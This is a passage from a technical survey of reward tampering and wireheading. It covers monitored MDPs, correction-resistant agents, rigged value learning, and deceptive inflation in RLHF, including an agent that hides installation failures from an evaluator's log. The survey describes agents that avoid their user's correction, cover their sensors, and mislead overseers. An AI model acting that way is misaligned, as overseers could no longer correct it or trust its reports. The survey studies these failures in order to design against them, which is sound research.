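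Suppose half of all patients do well, worth 1, and half do badly, worth 0. Doctors record 80 per cent of the good outcomes but only 20 per cent of the bad ones, so the average on record is 0.8 instead of 0.5. A later blood test is normal for 90 per cent of patients who did well and 30 per cent of those who did badly. The bridge function must satisfy

0.9 *b*(normal) + 0.1 *b*(abnormal) = 1
0.3 *b*(normal) + 0.7 *b*(abnormal) = 0,

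which gives *b*(normal) = 7/6 and *b*(abnormal) = −1/2. Neither value is a possible outcome for a patient, but the averages come out right. Over all patients, 60 per cent of tests are normal, and 0.6 × 7/6 − 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

The next state must depend on the reward, or it would carry no information about it. Once the state, action and reward are fixed, the next state must be unrelated to whether the reward was recorded. Every possible reward must also have some chance of being recorded. The monitor that hides every −1 fails this last requirement, so the bridge function can't help in that case.

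### Planning for the worst

An agent that can never see some of its rewards still has to act. Parisi and colleagues propose that it should choose the policy that does best in the worst version of the problem that fits its observations. Kazemipour and colleagues turn this into a working algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, an agent can move up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach an outcome it can never see, which may be a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent assumes the unseen outcome is a snake and takes the gold, even if the chest is there.

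The algorithm assumes the lowest possible reward for any environment state and action whose reward it has never seen. Once the agent sees the actual reward, it drops the assumption for good and no longer needs to monitor just to avoid an imaginary penalty. Counting every ⊥ as −10, by contrast, made the agent in the nine-cell grid monitor all the time, even though monitoring reduced its reward.

Pessimism could stop the agent from ever looking for rewards it has not yet seen, so the algorithm sets aside some episodes only for seeking them out. After *n* attempts without seeing a reward, the agent assumes the chance of seeing it is at most 1 − e^(−β/*n*), where β sets how persistent the agent is. With β = 3, this limit is 26 per cent after 10 failures and 3 per cent after 100, so the agent gradually stops seeking rewards that never appear.

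Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound on how long learning takes in a monitored decision process. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent is within ε of the best worst-case value, with high probability, on all but

|*S*| |*A*| *H* / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps. |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, *H* is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that the agent can see at all. A monitor that shows rewards 5 per cent of the time therefore makes the bound 20 times larger than one that always shows them. In a simpler problem with levers, they show that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

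They tested the algorithm on a grid with treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and several cells whose rewards the agent could never see. The algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid the unseen cells, even when the monitor worked only 5 per cent of the time. Telling it in advance how the monitor worked cut the number of steps by about 30 per cent. The exploration method from the corridor example kept visiting the unseen cells. Across 48 other tests, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in 5.

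The grid favoured pessimism because each unseen cell did carry a 10-point penalty. If those cells had held positive rewards, the same policy would have missed them. The older method also failed partly because it started with random guesses about the unseen rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues note that pessimistic guesses would eventually have led it to the right policy too.

### Guessing from similar cases

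A neural network can estimate rewards it hasn't seen by generalizing from ones it has. A table of rewards can't, because each entry is separate. Mohammedalamen and Bowling, in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a robot to water plants in a room with more than 10^18 possible states. It earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one. A network learned to predict the reward from the robot's view of the room.

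In one experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is unsolvable by the definition above, because the robot's experience cannot show that watering plants on the right is harmless. The robot watered plants on the right anyway and earned nearly as much reward there as on the left.

The experimenters then added cacti to the right half of the room, and the robot lost a point each time it watered one. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot watered them about as often. It had succeeded in the first experiment because the same rule happened to hold in both halves, and its rewards gave it no evidence about whether the rule did.

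The robot could have noticed that the cacti were new. Mohammedalamen and Bowling used such novelty in a third experiment, in which the robot saw rewards for plants and cacti on the left and encountered several unfamiliar plants on the right. They trained 500 networks from different random starting points. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and different for new ones. A cautious policy samples 10 networks at a time and plans for the average of the worst five, or for the single worst.

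Without this caution, the robot watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about 4 times per episode, almost as often as the ordinary plants nearby, though the figure varied a lot between runs. It probably did so because this plant's code in the robot's input was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. The cautious policies watered ordinary plants 16 to 30 per cent more often and the unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often, so an unfamiliar plant that did need water would have gone dry.

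## Agent designs that avoid wireheading

An agent that pursues an unobserved reward needs a way to judge how good each possible future would be. Designers can give it a scoring function to apply to the futures it imagines, or have it learn the function from what people tell it. Each approach prevents some kinds of tampering but not others.

The rocks-and-diamonds grid shows the differences well. In the version with two tiles that flip the signs of the rewards, the reward at step *t* is

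*R*ₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

where each Θ is +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the program starts with the signs the wrong way round, so it rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent walks over a third tile, where the user stands, the user corrects both signs.

If the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, an ordinary reward-maximiser makes both signs positive, gathers everything and earns 3 points a step. Under the designers' rule, this behaviour is worth 1 − 2 = −1.

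### Scoring the future with today's function

An ordinary agent predicts the number its scoring program will produce. It could instead run the program itself on each future it imagines. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, calls this an observation-utility maximiser. If *h* is a possible history of actions and observations, and *U* is the scoring function the agent has now, it picks the action *a* that maximises

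Σₕ P(*h* | *a*) *U*(*h*).

The ordinary agent uses the same probabilities, but in place of *U*(*h*) it has the sum of the reward signals it would receive.

Suppose the floor robot considers rewriting its display program to show 0 forever, and then resting. An ordinary reward-maximiser values this plan at 0. An observation-utility agent predicts the pictures its camera would take and scores them with its current program. On four days in ten the picture would show an unmopped puddle, so the plan scores −4 on average. Looking at the floor and mopping it when wet scores −0.4, so the robot leaves the program alone.

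Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), compare using the program to evaluate plans with building a guard into the program, such as a penalty for trying to modify it. An agent that wants high output from the program still gains by disabling the guard. An agent that uses the program to evaluate its plans needs no guard, because a plan to modify the program gets a low score.

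If *U* depends only on the pictures, the robot still covers its camera, since a black picture still scores 0. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box for the same reason. A function of the whole history could give covering the camera a low score. Everitt and colleagues point out that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. In a version of their grid where the agent can stick false pictures to its camera, the function would reward the agent only if it took one step up, walked right and then stopped. But designers who knew the right moves could more easily program them directly.

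### Scoring a model of the world

In 2012, Hibbard proposed applying the function to the agent's model of the world instead. The agent is then a utility agent, which maximises Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) *u*(*s*) over the states *s* in its model, and a black picture matters only as evidence about the floor.

This fails if *u* depends on the sensors, which are also part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a *u* equal to the number the agent's sensors report. This *u* is a function of the state, but the agent maximises it by altering its sensors. To exclude such cases, the paper separates the condition of the sensors from the rest of the state and requires *u* to depend only on the rest.

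A weaker condition also helps. If altering the sensors can change *u* by at most ε, the agent will give up at most ε of real value to alter them. The paper suggests that a function that adds up scores for many small parts of the world might meet this condition, because the sensors make up only a few of those parts.

In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the reward function takes the agent's belief *B*ₜ as its input, and the agent maximises the expected sum of *R*(*B*ₜ). The function has to match the way the agent's model encodes beliefs. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence in a dry floor as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A function written for the first model would reward the wrong floors if it were used with the second.

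The belief also has to describe the right part of the world. In the grid with the false pictures, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can put a picture of a diamond over each of them. If it tries to add a fifth picture, all of them come off and it sees the real tiles again. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a model predict future observations, because the agent may see them again. If no future observation could reveal the real diamonds, training the model to predict observations would not encourage it to track them.

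### Why some agents resist correction

An agent that keeps the same function forever also keeps any mistakes in it. In the grid, it would keep gathering rocks whatever the user did. Designers therefore want to be able to change the function without giving the agent a reason to change it.

According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem, while designing "Gödel machines", agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent evaluate future states with the reward function it has at the time of choosing. At step *k*, it maximises the expected value of

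*R*(*S*ₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + *R*(*S*ₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + *R*(*S*ₘ; Θₖ),

where *S* is the state and Θₖ stands for the function's settings at step *k*. An ordinary agent would use the later settings Θₖ₊₁, Θₖ₊₂ and so on, and could gain by changing them. Everitt and colleagues call Schmidhuber's method current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function.

If the user changes the function, the agent's aims change with it. Whether the agent resists depends on whether its plans take this into account. Suppose the agent in the grid can walk over the user's tile or take a detour. Walking over the tile would leave it 20 steps with everything in place in the goal area, and the detour would leave it 18. It currently values a rock at +1 and a diamond at −1.

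If the agent takes the detour, it will have two rocks in the goal area for 18 steps, which is worth 36. If it takes the short route, the user will correct the signs. The agent will then put the diamond in the goal area and leave the rocks outside, which is worth 20 × (−1) = −20 under its current function. An agent that foresees this takes the detour and gathers rocks.

An agent that ignores the coming change plans as if it will always choose by its present reward function. It values the short route at 20 × 2 = 40, walks over the user's tile and then gathers the diamond. It accepts the correction because it plans on a false assumption about its future behaviour. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-ignoring" and one that plans for the change "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, a change in the agent's preferred plan from one step to the next.

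Neither agent has a reason to flip the signs itself. But Everitt and colleagues also count avoiding the user as tampering, because the designers assumed the agent would not do this. By this definition, the TI-considering agent still tampers. Its behaviour matches Stephen Omohundro's argument that agents will try to preserve their goals so that their future actions serve their current goals.

Which agent is better depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. The TI-ignoring agent is simpler to build, but it can waste effort by spending several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, having to push them out again. It also has no reason to seek correction, so if the user's tile were off its route, it would gather rocks for the whole episode.

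The choice of learning algorithm may determine whether an agent ignores later changes, even if no one intends it to. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best action next, while a related algorithm, SARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may ignore later changes and that some versions of SARSA may take them into account.

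### Private, state-based and uninformative

These results depend on three assumptions about the reward function.

It must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The reward function must be *state-based*, so that the reward for a step depends on the state at that step and not on which reward function the agent has at the time. A function that gave a bonus for every step on which the signs were reversed would give the agent a reason to reverse them.

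The reward function must also be *uninformative*, meaning that the agent can learn nothing more from it about how the world will change. Suppose the floor robot's owner doubles the penalty for wet floors whenever rain is forecast. The new penalty would help the robot predict puddles, so a TI-considering robot might interfere with the function just to see how the owner responds.

If all three assumptions hold, a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will never see later versions of the function, so it has no reason to influence it at all, even if only the first two assumptions hold.

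Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings won't fully satisfy the assumptions. The privacy assumption seems especially likely to fail for an agent that works with people, since they will form views about what it wants and treat it accordingly.

### Demski's easy and hard problems

An agent that predicts its reward has an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. Using the present function to evaluate plans solves this problem, which Demski calls the "easy problem of wireheading" in the essay *Stable Pointers to Value II*. The "hard problem" arises when the function has to measure something like how much a person likes a plan, because the agent can often manipulate such a measure without touching the function.

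*Embedded Agency* gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An agent that tries to satisfy people's preferences might give them the drug, because their new preferences would be easy to satisfy. The agent's reward function would be intact, and the agent could know exactly what it had done.

The easy problem roughly corresponds to reward function tampering, and the hard problem to tampering with the people or feedback that determine the reward function. Input tampering doesn't fit neatly into either category.

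Learning the function from examples doesn't necessarily help. Demski imagines training a system to recognize when someone has built a bridge. If the system judges camera images, a video of a bridge can fool it. Designers could have it judge the state of its world model instead, as Hibbard proposed, so that a video no longer counts. But the system might then learn that "building a bridge" means "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building during training". This hypothesis fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. Counterexamples can't rule it out, because people would have to label the same situation both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building. Cohen and colleagues find the same ambiguity in rewards.

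Demski suggests letting people judge the hypotheses more directly. People could label imaginary worlds that contain bridges but nobody to label the bridges, which would separate the two meanings. The system would then have to explain its model of the world in terms people understand, which Demski considers a difficult problem in itself.

### Value reinforcement learning

Designers who can't write the function can still send rewards and have the agent treat them as evidence about it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives the agent two sets of beliefs. *B* predicts which state an action will lead to and which reward signal the agent will then see. *C* says how likely each utility function *u* is to be the true one. The value of an action is

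*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *B*(*r* | *s*) *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) *u*(*s*),

where the sum runs over all states *s*, signals *r* and utility functions *u*. With this formula alone, the agent takes every signal at face value and so still wireheads. To prevent that, the paper restricts it to actions for which

*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*)

for every signal *r*, in every state the action might lead to. The left side is the probability of seeing *r*, including any effect of tampering. The right side is the probability that the true utility of the state is *r*. If the sensor is honest, the two should be equal.

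In the paper's chess example, the agent considers two rules, both of which give 0 for a neutral position. The true rule, which the agent gives a probability of two-thirds, gives −1 for losing. The other rule, with a probability of one-third, gives +1 for losing. An unrestricted agent can lose on purpose and make its sensor always read 1. It then treats the reading as proof that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

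The restriction forbids this plan, because the agent is certain to see a 1 but gives only a one-third probability to a true utility of 1. If the agent loses with an honest sensor, it expects ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so it prefers the neutral position. In general, the value of every permitted action reduces to

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *C*(*u*) *u*(*s*).

The signal no longer appears in the agent's objective, so the agent gains nothing by altering it. The designers only have to compare two probabilities, without listing the actions that count as tampering or finding the sensors inside the agent's model.

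The restriction still allows some tampering. In the neutral position, both rules give 0, so the agent may fix its sensor at 0. If the two rules were equally likely, the agent could also lose while using a sensor that swaps 1 and −1. It would see each number half the time, as it would with an accurate sensor, but would then believe the wrong rule. The paper says the agent may swap the signs even when the odds are two to one, but this appears to be a mistake, since the agent would then see a 1 with probability two-thirds instead of one-third. The paper defends the restriction by arguing that tampering usually takes deliberate effort, so an agent with no incentive to tamper is unlikely to do so.

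The paper also tests the idea in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combines one of five situations with one of four sensors: an accurate one, one that reverses the sign of the reward, one fixed at −3 and one fixed at 3. The ordinary agent always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. Under most settings, the restriction limited the other agent to states with accurate sensors. This confirms that the calculation works, but the agents only had to pick a state and didn't have to learn how tampering worked.

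The designers still have to make *C* agree with *B* wherever the sensor is accurate. In the toy model, they did this by working out the probabilities of ten candidate utility functions from two states where they knew the sensor was accurate. A real system might have far more candidates, and it isn't clear how well an approximate match would work. The candidates may also include the rule that utility is whatever the sensor reports, which fits every signal even if the agent has tampered with the sensor. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

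If designers dropped the signal from the formula and had the agent maximise the simpler expression directly, updating *C* after each reward, the agent's goal would change slightly with every update. Like the TI-considering agent in the grid, it might avoid learning in order to keep its present goal. Value reinforcement learning avoids this problem by evaluating each future with the beliefs the agent would have in that future.

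### Learning the function directly

In direct Bayesian learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward itself:

E[*R*(*S*ₖ₊₁; Θ\*) + … + *R*(*S*ₘ; Θ\*)],

where Θ\* is the function the designers intend. The agent never observes Θ\*, but it uses data from the user, such as instructions, corrections or demonstrations, to update its beliefs about it.

Suppose the agent in the grid thinks the designers are equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and that each item of the unwanted kind counts as −1. If it asks the user first, it will gather two rocks or one diamond a step, depending on the answer, and earn an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 points a step. If it doesn't ask, anything it gathers is worth 0 on average. So it goes to the user as soon as possible, as Everitt and colleagues predict for an agent that knows the user is trustworthy.

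*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the theory of the value of information to agents that are uncertain about their own values. It proves that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine those values has strictly positive expected utility. This supports the claim that agents have an incentive to ask, but it doesn't guarantee that they will interpret the answer correctly.

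Suppose the agent can forge a message from the user that says "rocks". If it knows that a forged message carries no information, it still expects 0 points a step. If it believes the forgery, it expects 2, more than the 1.5 it expects from asking the user. Whether it prefers to forge the message therefore depends on its *likelihood*, its model of how the data relate to Θ\*.

The agent can't learn the likelihood from experience because it never observes Θ\*, so designers have to supply it. One common choice assumes that people tend to act in ways that achieve their aims, but this doesn't cover data that the agent has altered. A wrong likelihood can also cause the agent to judge a genuine correction uninformative and ignore it.

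Everitt and colleagues adapt their three assumptions to the user's data. The data must affect the world only through the agent's actions, the reward must not depend on the data, and the data must be informative only about Θ\*. The agent's only possible reason to influence the data is then to make them more informative. It therefore has no incentive to forge data, but it may still have one to interrogate the user forcefully.

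Programmers trying to build a direct learner could easily build a TI-ignoring agent by mistake, by having it evaluate every future using its current best guess at Θ\*. Such an agent has no incentive to go to the user. When a direct learner evaluates a future, it must account for what it would learn about Θ\* along the way.

### Rigging the answer

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, warns about agents that learn their values while they work. These agents act on their current values, so they have many opportunities to influence what they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* makes this precise with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker is easy and earns 10 points if the goal is to be a banker, while becoming a doctor earns 1 point if the goal is to be a doctor.

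Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother leads to 10 points and asking the father leads to 1, so the child asks the mother. The paper calls this learning process *riggable*, because the child's choice changes the goal it can expect to end up with.

Now suppose that asking the mother also loses a point, whatever the goal.

| Whom the child asks | If banker is the goal | If doctor is the goal | What the child gets |
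|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | 9, as a banker |
| Father | 10 | 1 | 1, as a doctor |

Asking the father is better for both goals, but the child still asks the mother because doing so yields a reward of 9 instead of 1. The agent gives up reward under every goal it might have in order to get the easier goal. The paper proves that this can't happen if the learning process is unriggable, meaning that the agent's choices don't affect the average of the goals it might learn. If the process is riggable, there is always some way to reassign the reward functions that leads to such a sacrifice.

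A process in which the agent only learns facts about the environment is *uninfluenceable*. For example, if a child's parents always agree, the child learns the same thing from either one. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

The paper illustrates the difference with a game of chess in which a coin toss decides the agent's colour. The agent normally earns a point if its colour wins, but before the toss it can reverse the reward so that it earns a point if the other colour wins. Each colour still has a 50 per cent chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

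The sensor that swaps 1 and −1 has a similar effect in value reinforcement learning. It leaves the agent's average belief unchanged but reverses what the agent learns. The proof covers only a single action, so it doesn't show whether an agent could exploit this in later actions.

Uninfluenceable learning is hard to combine with human correction. According to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, the designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. If the agent learns by asking a parent, for example, they would have to define what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

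### Asking what would have happened

Counterfactual reward can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The paper explains it with instructions in an envelope. An agent can't change its goal if the goal is whatever someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, but it can write its own instructions if the goal is whatever the envelope contains an hour from now. If the goal is what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent learns nothing about the goal by writing its own instructions.

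Everitt and colleagues express this with a fixed "safe" policy, chosen to have little influence on the user. The agent maximises the expected value of

*R*(*S*ₖ₊₁; Θ̃ₖ₊₁) + … + *R*(*S*ₘ; Θ̃ₘ),

where Θ̃ is the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed the safe policy. The states *S* are the ones its real actions lead to. In the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. If the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can work out that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers the diamond.

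*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* tests the method in a grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The agent loses 0.1 points per step. The standard agent gives the two goals equal weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it gets. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say, which counts as the correct goal in the experiment.

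| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Value it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

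In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor" but avoids asking so that it can still count half the value of the money. This is avoidance of bad news about the agent's goal instead of the state of the world.

The counterfactual method also makes the likelihood easier to specify. The agent can learn how people form and change reward functions by watching them, provided they would behave the same way under the safe policy. But it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under that policy. Suppose the floor robot's safe policy is to stay in its dock. If the owner tells it to stop using a mop that scratches the floor, the robot may ignore the instruction because the owner would not have seen any scratches if it had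 stayed in its dock.

### The designs in the grid

With one diamond and two rocks, the designs do the following in the grid with the user and the sign-flipping tiles.

| Design | What the agent does | Value to the designers per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward-maximiser | Makes both signs positive and gathers everything | −1 |
| Current function, TI-considering | Avoids the user and gathers the rocks | −2 |
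| Current function, TI-ignoring | Walks over the user's tile and gathers the diamond | 1 |
| Direct learning | Goes to the user, then gathers the diamond | 1 |
| Counterfactual reward | Works out what the user would want and gathers the diamond | 1 |

The TI-considering agent leaves the signs alone but still does worse than the ordinary one, because its initial function was wrong and it protects that function from correction. If the initial function had been right and the user's tile had been faulty, the TI-considering agent would have done well and the TI-ignoring agent would have gone wrong.

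The three successful agents would also behave differently from one another if the grid changed. If the user were a few steps off the route, the TI-ignoring agent would keep gathering rocks, while the direct learner would go out of its way to ask the user. If the agent's own actions changed the user's mind, a TI-ignoring agent whose route crossed the user's tile would adopt the new reward function, while the counterfactual agent might not.

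None of these designs alone deals with false pictures on the camera, so Everitt and colleagues combine them with a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as its input. They also suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with a TI-ignoring approach to changes in the learning process. The agent would plan for what it might learn from the user, but would have no reason to stop the user from replacing the learning process. If learning started to go wrong, the user could switch to a process that always returned the current reward function, and then correct that function by hand.

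## When the overseer can be misled

In the grid, the agent that learned directly from the user went to the user because it knew the user was trustworthy. But even an honest user can give bad feedback if they have seen only part of what happened.

Hiding the reward from the robot doesn't help when the overseer can be misled. Suppose the floor robot's owner marks its work each evening, and the robot sometimes mops up a puddle and sometimes pulls the rug over it. The room looks dry either way, so if using the rug leaves the robot more time for the other rooms, covering the puddle earns a higher mark than mopping it up.

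Unlike the logger that stored the robot's hidden score, an owner who has found puddles under the rug before may distrust a room that looks dry. How much the robot gains by hiding a puddle therefore depends on what its owner believes.

### How good it looks and how good it is

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of examples of a model's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on that function. In the analysis, the policy sees the full state but the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and usually prefers the behaviour with the higher expected reward under that belief.

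That figure is the behaviour's apparent reward. If the same events always produce the same observations, and the evaluator makes unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy with the highest average apparent reward. This doesn't depend on what the policy sees of its own reward, so hiding the reward from it doesn't change which policy RLHF favours.

Apparent and true reward agree on average in one case, when the evaluator knows exactly how the policy behaves and how the world works, and updates correctly. Overestimates and underestimates then cancel out, much as in the conservation of expected evidence. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and an evaluator who already knew how the policy behaved would have little need to evaluate it.

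### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can err in either direction. The overestimation error is the amount by which apparent reward exceeds true reward, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when the other is positive. On average, therefore,

apparent reward = true reward + overestimation error − underestimation error.

Lang and colleagues compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true reward. The policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its apparent reward are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true reward are both lower. Neither definition requires intent on the policy's part.

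Overjustification gives the evaluator a more accurate picture, but it can use up time or effort needed for other things. Lang and colleagues imagine a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes, but spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that when RLHF favours a policy that isn't truly best, and doesn't also favour the truly best one, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The favoured policy has more apparent reward than the best policy but less true reward, so by the equation above, its overestimation error minus its underestimation error must be larger. This requires a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification.

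### The missing error message

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add to its command a standard instruction that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves no error in the log.

Stopping after installing the drivers is worth 1 point. Going on to install CUDA brings the total to 11 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails. The user dislikes a hidden failure by a further *r* points, so it is worth −5 if *r* is 1.

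A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. Suppose the evaluator considers these equally likely. The log then has an apparent reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, better than the −4 for a visible failure. If the installation succeeds half the time, the three sensible plans compare as follows.

| Plan | True reward | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|
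| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and discard any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to discard errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5 points.

A more suspicious evaluator can prevent it. If *p* is the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure on seeing a silent log, the log's apparent reward is 1 − *p*(5 + *r*). This beats a visible failure when

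*p* < 5/(5 + *r*).

With *r* = 1, honest logging is favoured only if the evaluator is more than 83 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. If the user minded hidden failures more, say with *r* = 5, being more than 50 per cent sure would be enough.

But suspicion can also harm the user. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers. An evaluator who is 90 per cent suspicious values the resulting silent log at −4.4. Trying the installation with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to prove that it isn't hiding a failure. This behaviour, called overjustification, leaves the user 3.5 points worse off than if the agent had stopped.

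No level of suspicion on the evaluator's part leads to the right policy in this second case. Discarding errors always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because it produces either the same log, with no error shown, or a visible success. The agent learns to hide its failures if the evaluator is trusting, and to make pointless attempts where the evaluator can see them if the evaluator is suspicious.

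Silence can also mislead an evaluator. In another of their examples, the software NumPy leaves no message when it installs successfully. An evaluator who assumes that silence means success can teach the agent to skip the installation, while one who assumes it means failure can teach the agent to print a long report that the user doesn't want to read.

Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training reward functions on simulated choices. In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to honest logging exactly where the formula predicted. The simulated evaluator followed the model perfectly, so this result confirms the mathematics but does not show how suspicious real people are.

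### Interpreting mistaken feedback

A learning program that knew what the evaluator believed could interpret the feedback accordingly. In one early RLHF experiment, people watching a video thought a simulated robot hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Their feedback was good evidence that they approved of grasping, but the program mistakenly treated it as approval of what the hand had actually done.

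Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four cases where ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong policy. It produced the right policy in three, although they attribute one of those to luck. It failed in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the feedback determines only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function that assigns a very high value to success with errors discarded, and a very low one to ordinary success, fits the feedback just as well as the true function. A policy trained on it would hide errors even though the program had modelled the evaluator correctly.

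Their method also requires a person to have a belief about every complete sequence of events, which no one does. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a hand grasped a ball. The true value of an episode is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The person's feedback is the same sum, but over the features the person believes were present.

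Suppose the floor robot's owner cares about two features, the number of puddles mopped and the number hidden. The owner sees a dry room, believes the robot has mopped one puddle and hidden none, and gives a mark of 1. The program can infer that mopping a puddle is worth 1. If nothing the owner sees ever suggests a hidden puddle, the program can't learn from the marks what a hidden puddle is worth. But if a damp rug makes the owner believe in one hidden puddle and give −10, the program can work out both values. Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator's beliefs *complete* when feedback based on those beliefs determines the value of everything that can happen.

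To apply the −10 to puddles the owner never noticed, the program must then recognise them in the full record of what the robot did. It also needs the owner's list of features, which nobody has written down. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model is enough if it is complete and can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, in the hope that a simple linear translation connects these to human concepts. They offer this as a proposal, without experiments, and it relies on the AI model having represented the relevant facts.

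### True and observed reward

A misled evaluator is one of many reasons why feedback may be wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put them all into one model. Each state *s* has a true reward *Ṙ*(*s*) between 0 and 1, but the agent receives an observed reward

*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*Ṙ*(*s*)),

where *C*ₛ is a corruption function that may differ from state to state. In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, *C*ₛ turns every true reward into 1. In a room where the sensor works, it leaves the reward unchanged. The designers judge the robot by its true reward.

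If there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can be sure of doing well. For every possible world, there is another in which each true reward *x* becomes 1 − *x* and the corruption changes to match, so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds and behaves identically in both. After *t* steps, its total true rewards in the two worlds add up to *t*, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, a robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead may live in the world where the shower's reward was genuine and the cakes' was corrupt.

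Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can go wherever it likes and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. An agent that maximises observed reward may still do almost as badly as possible, and so may one that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward. If 100 states might be corrupt, the worst-case regret of either agent approaches 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1.

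This result is consistent with the earlier argument that an agent that treats reward as evidence has no incentive to tamper. The second agent doesn't want a false reading, but it can't find out which readings are false, so it settles in whichever state seems best. Also, Good's theorem concerns the average outcome under the agent's beliefs, while this result concerns the worst world those beliefs allow.

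### Feedback from somewhere else

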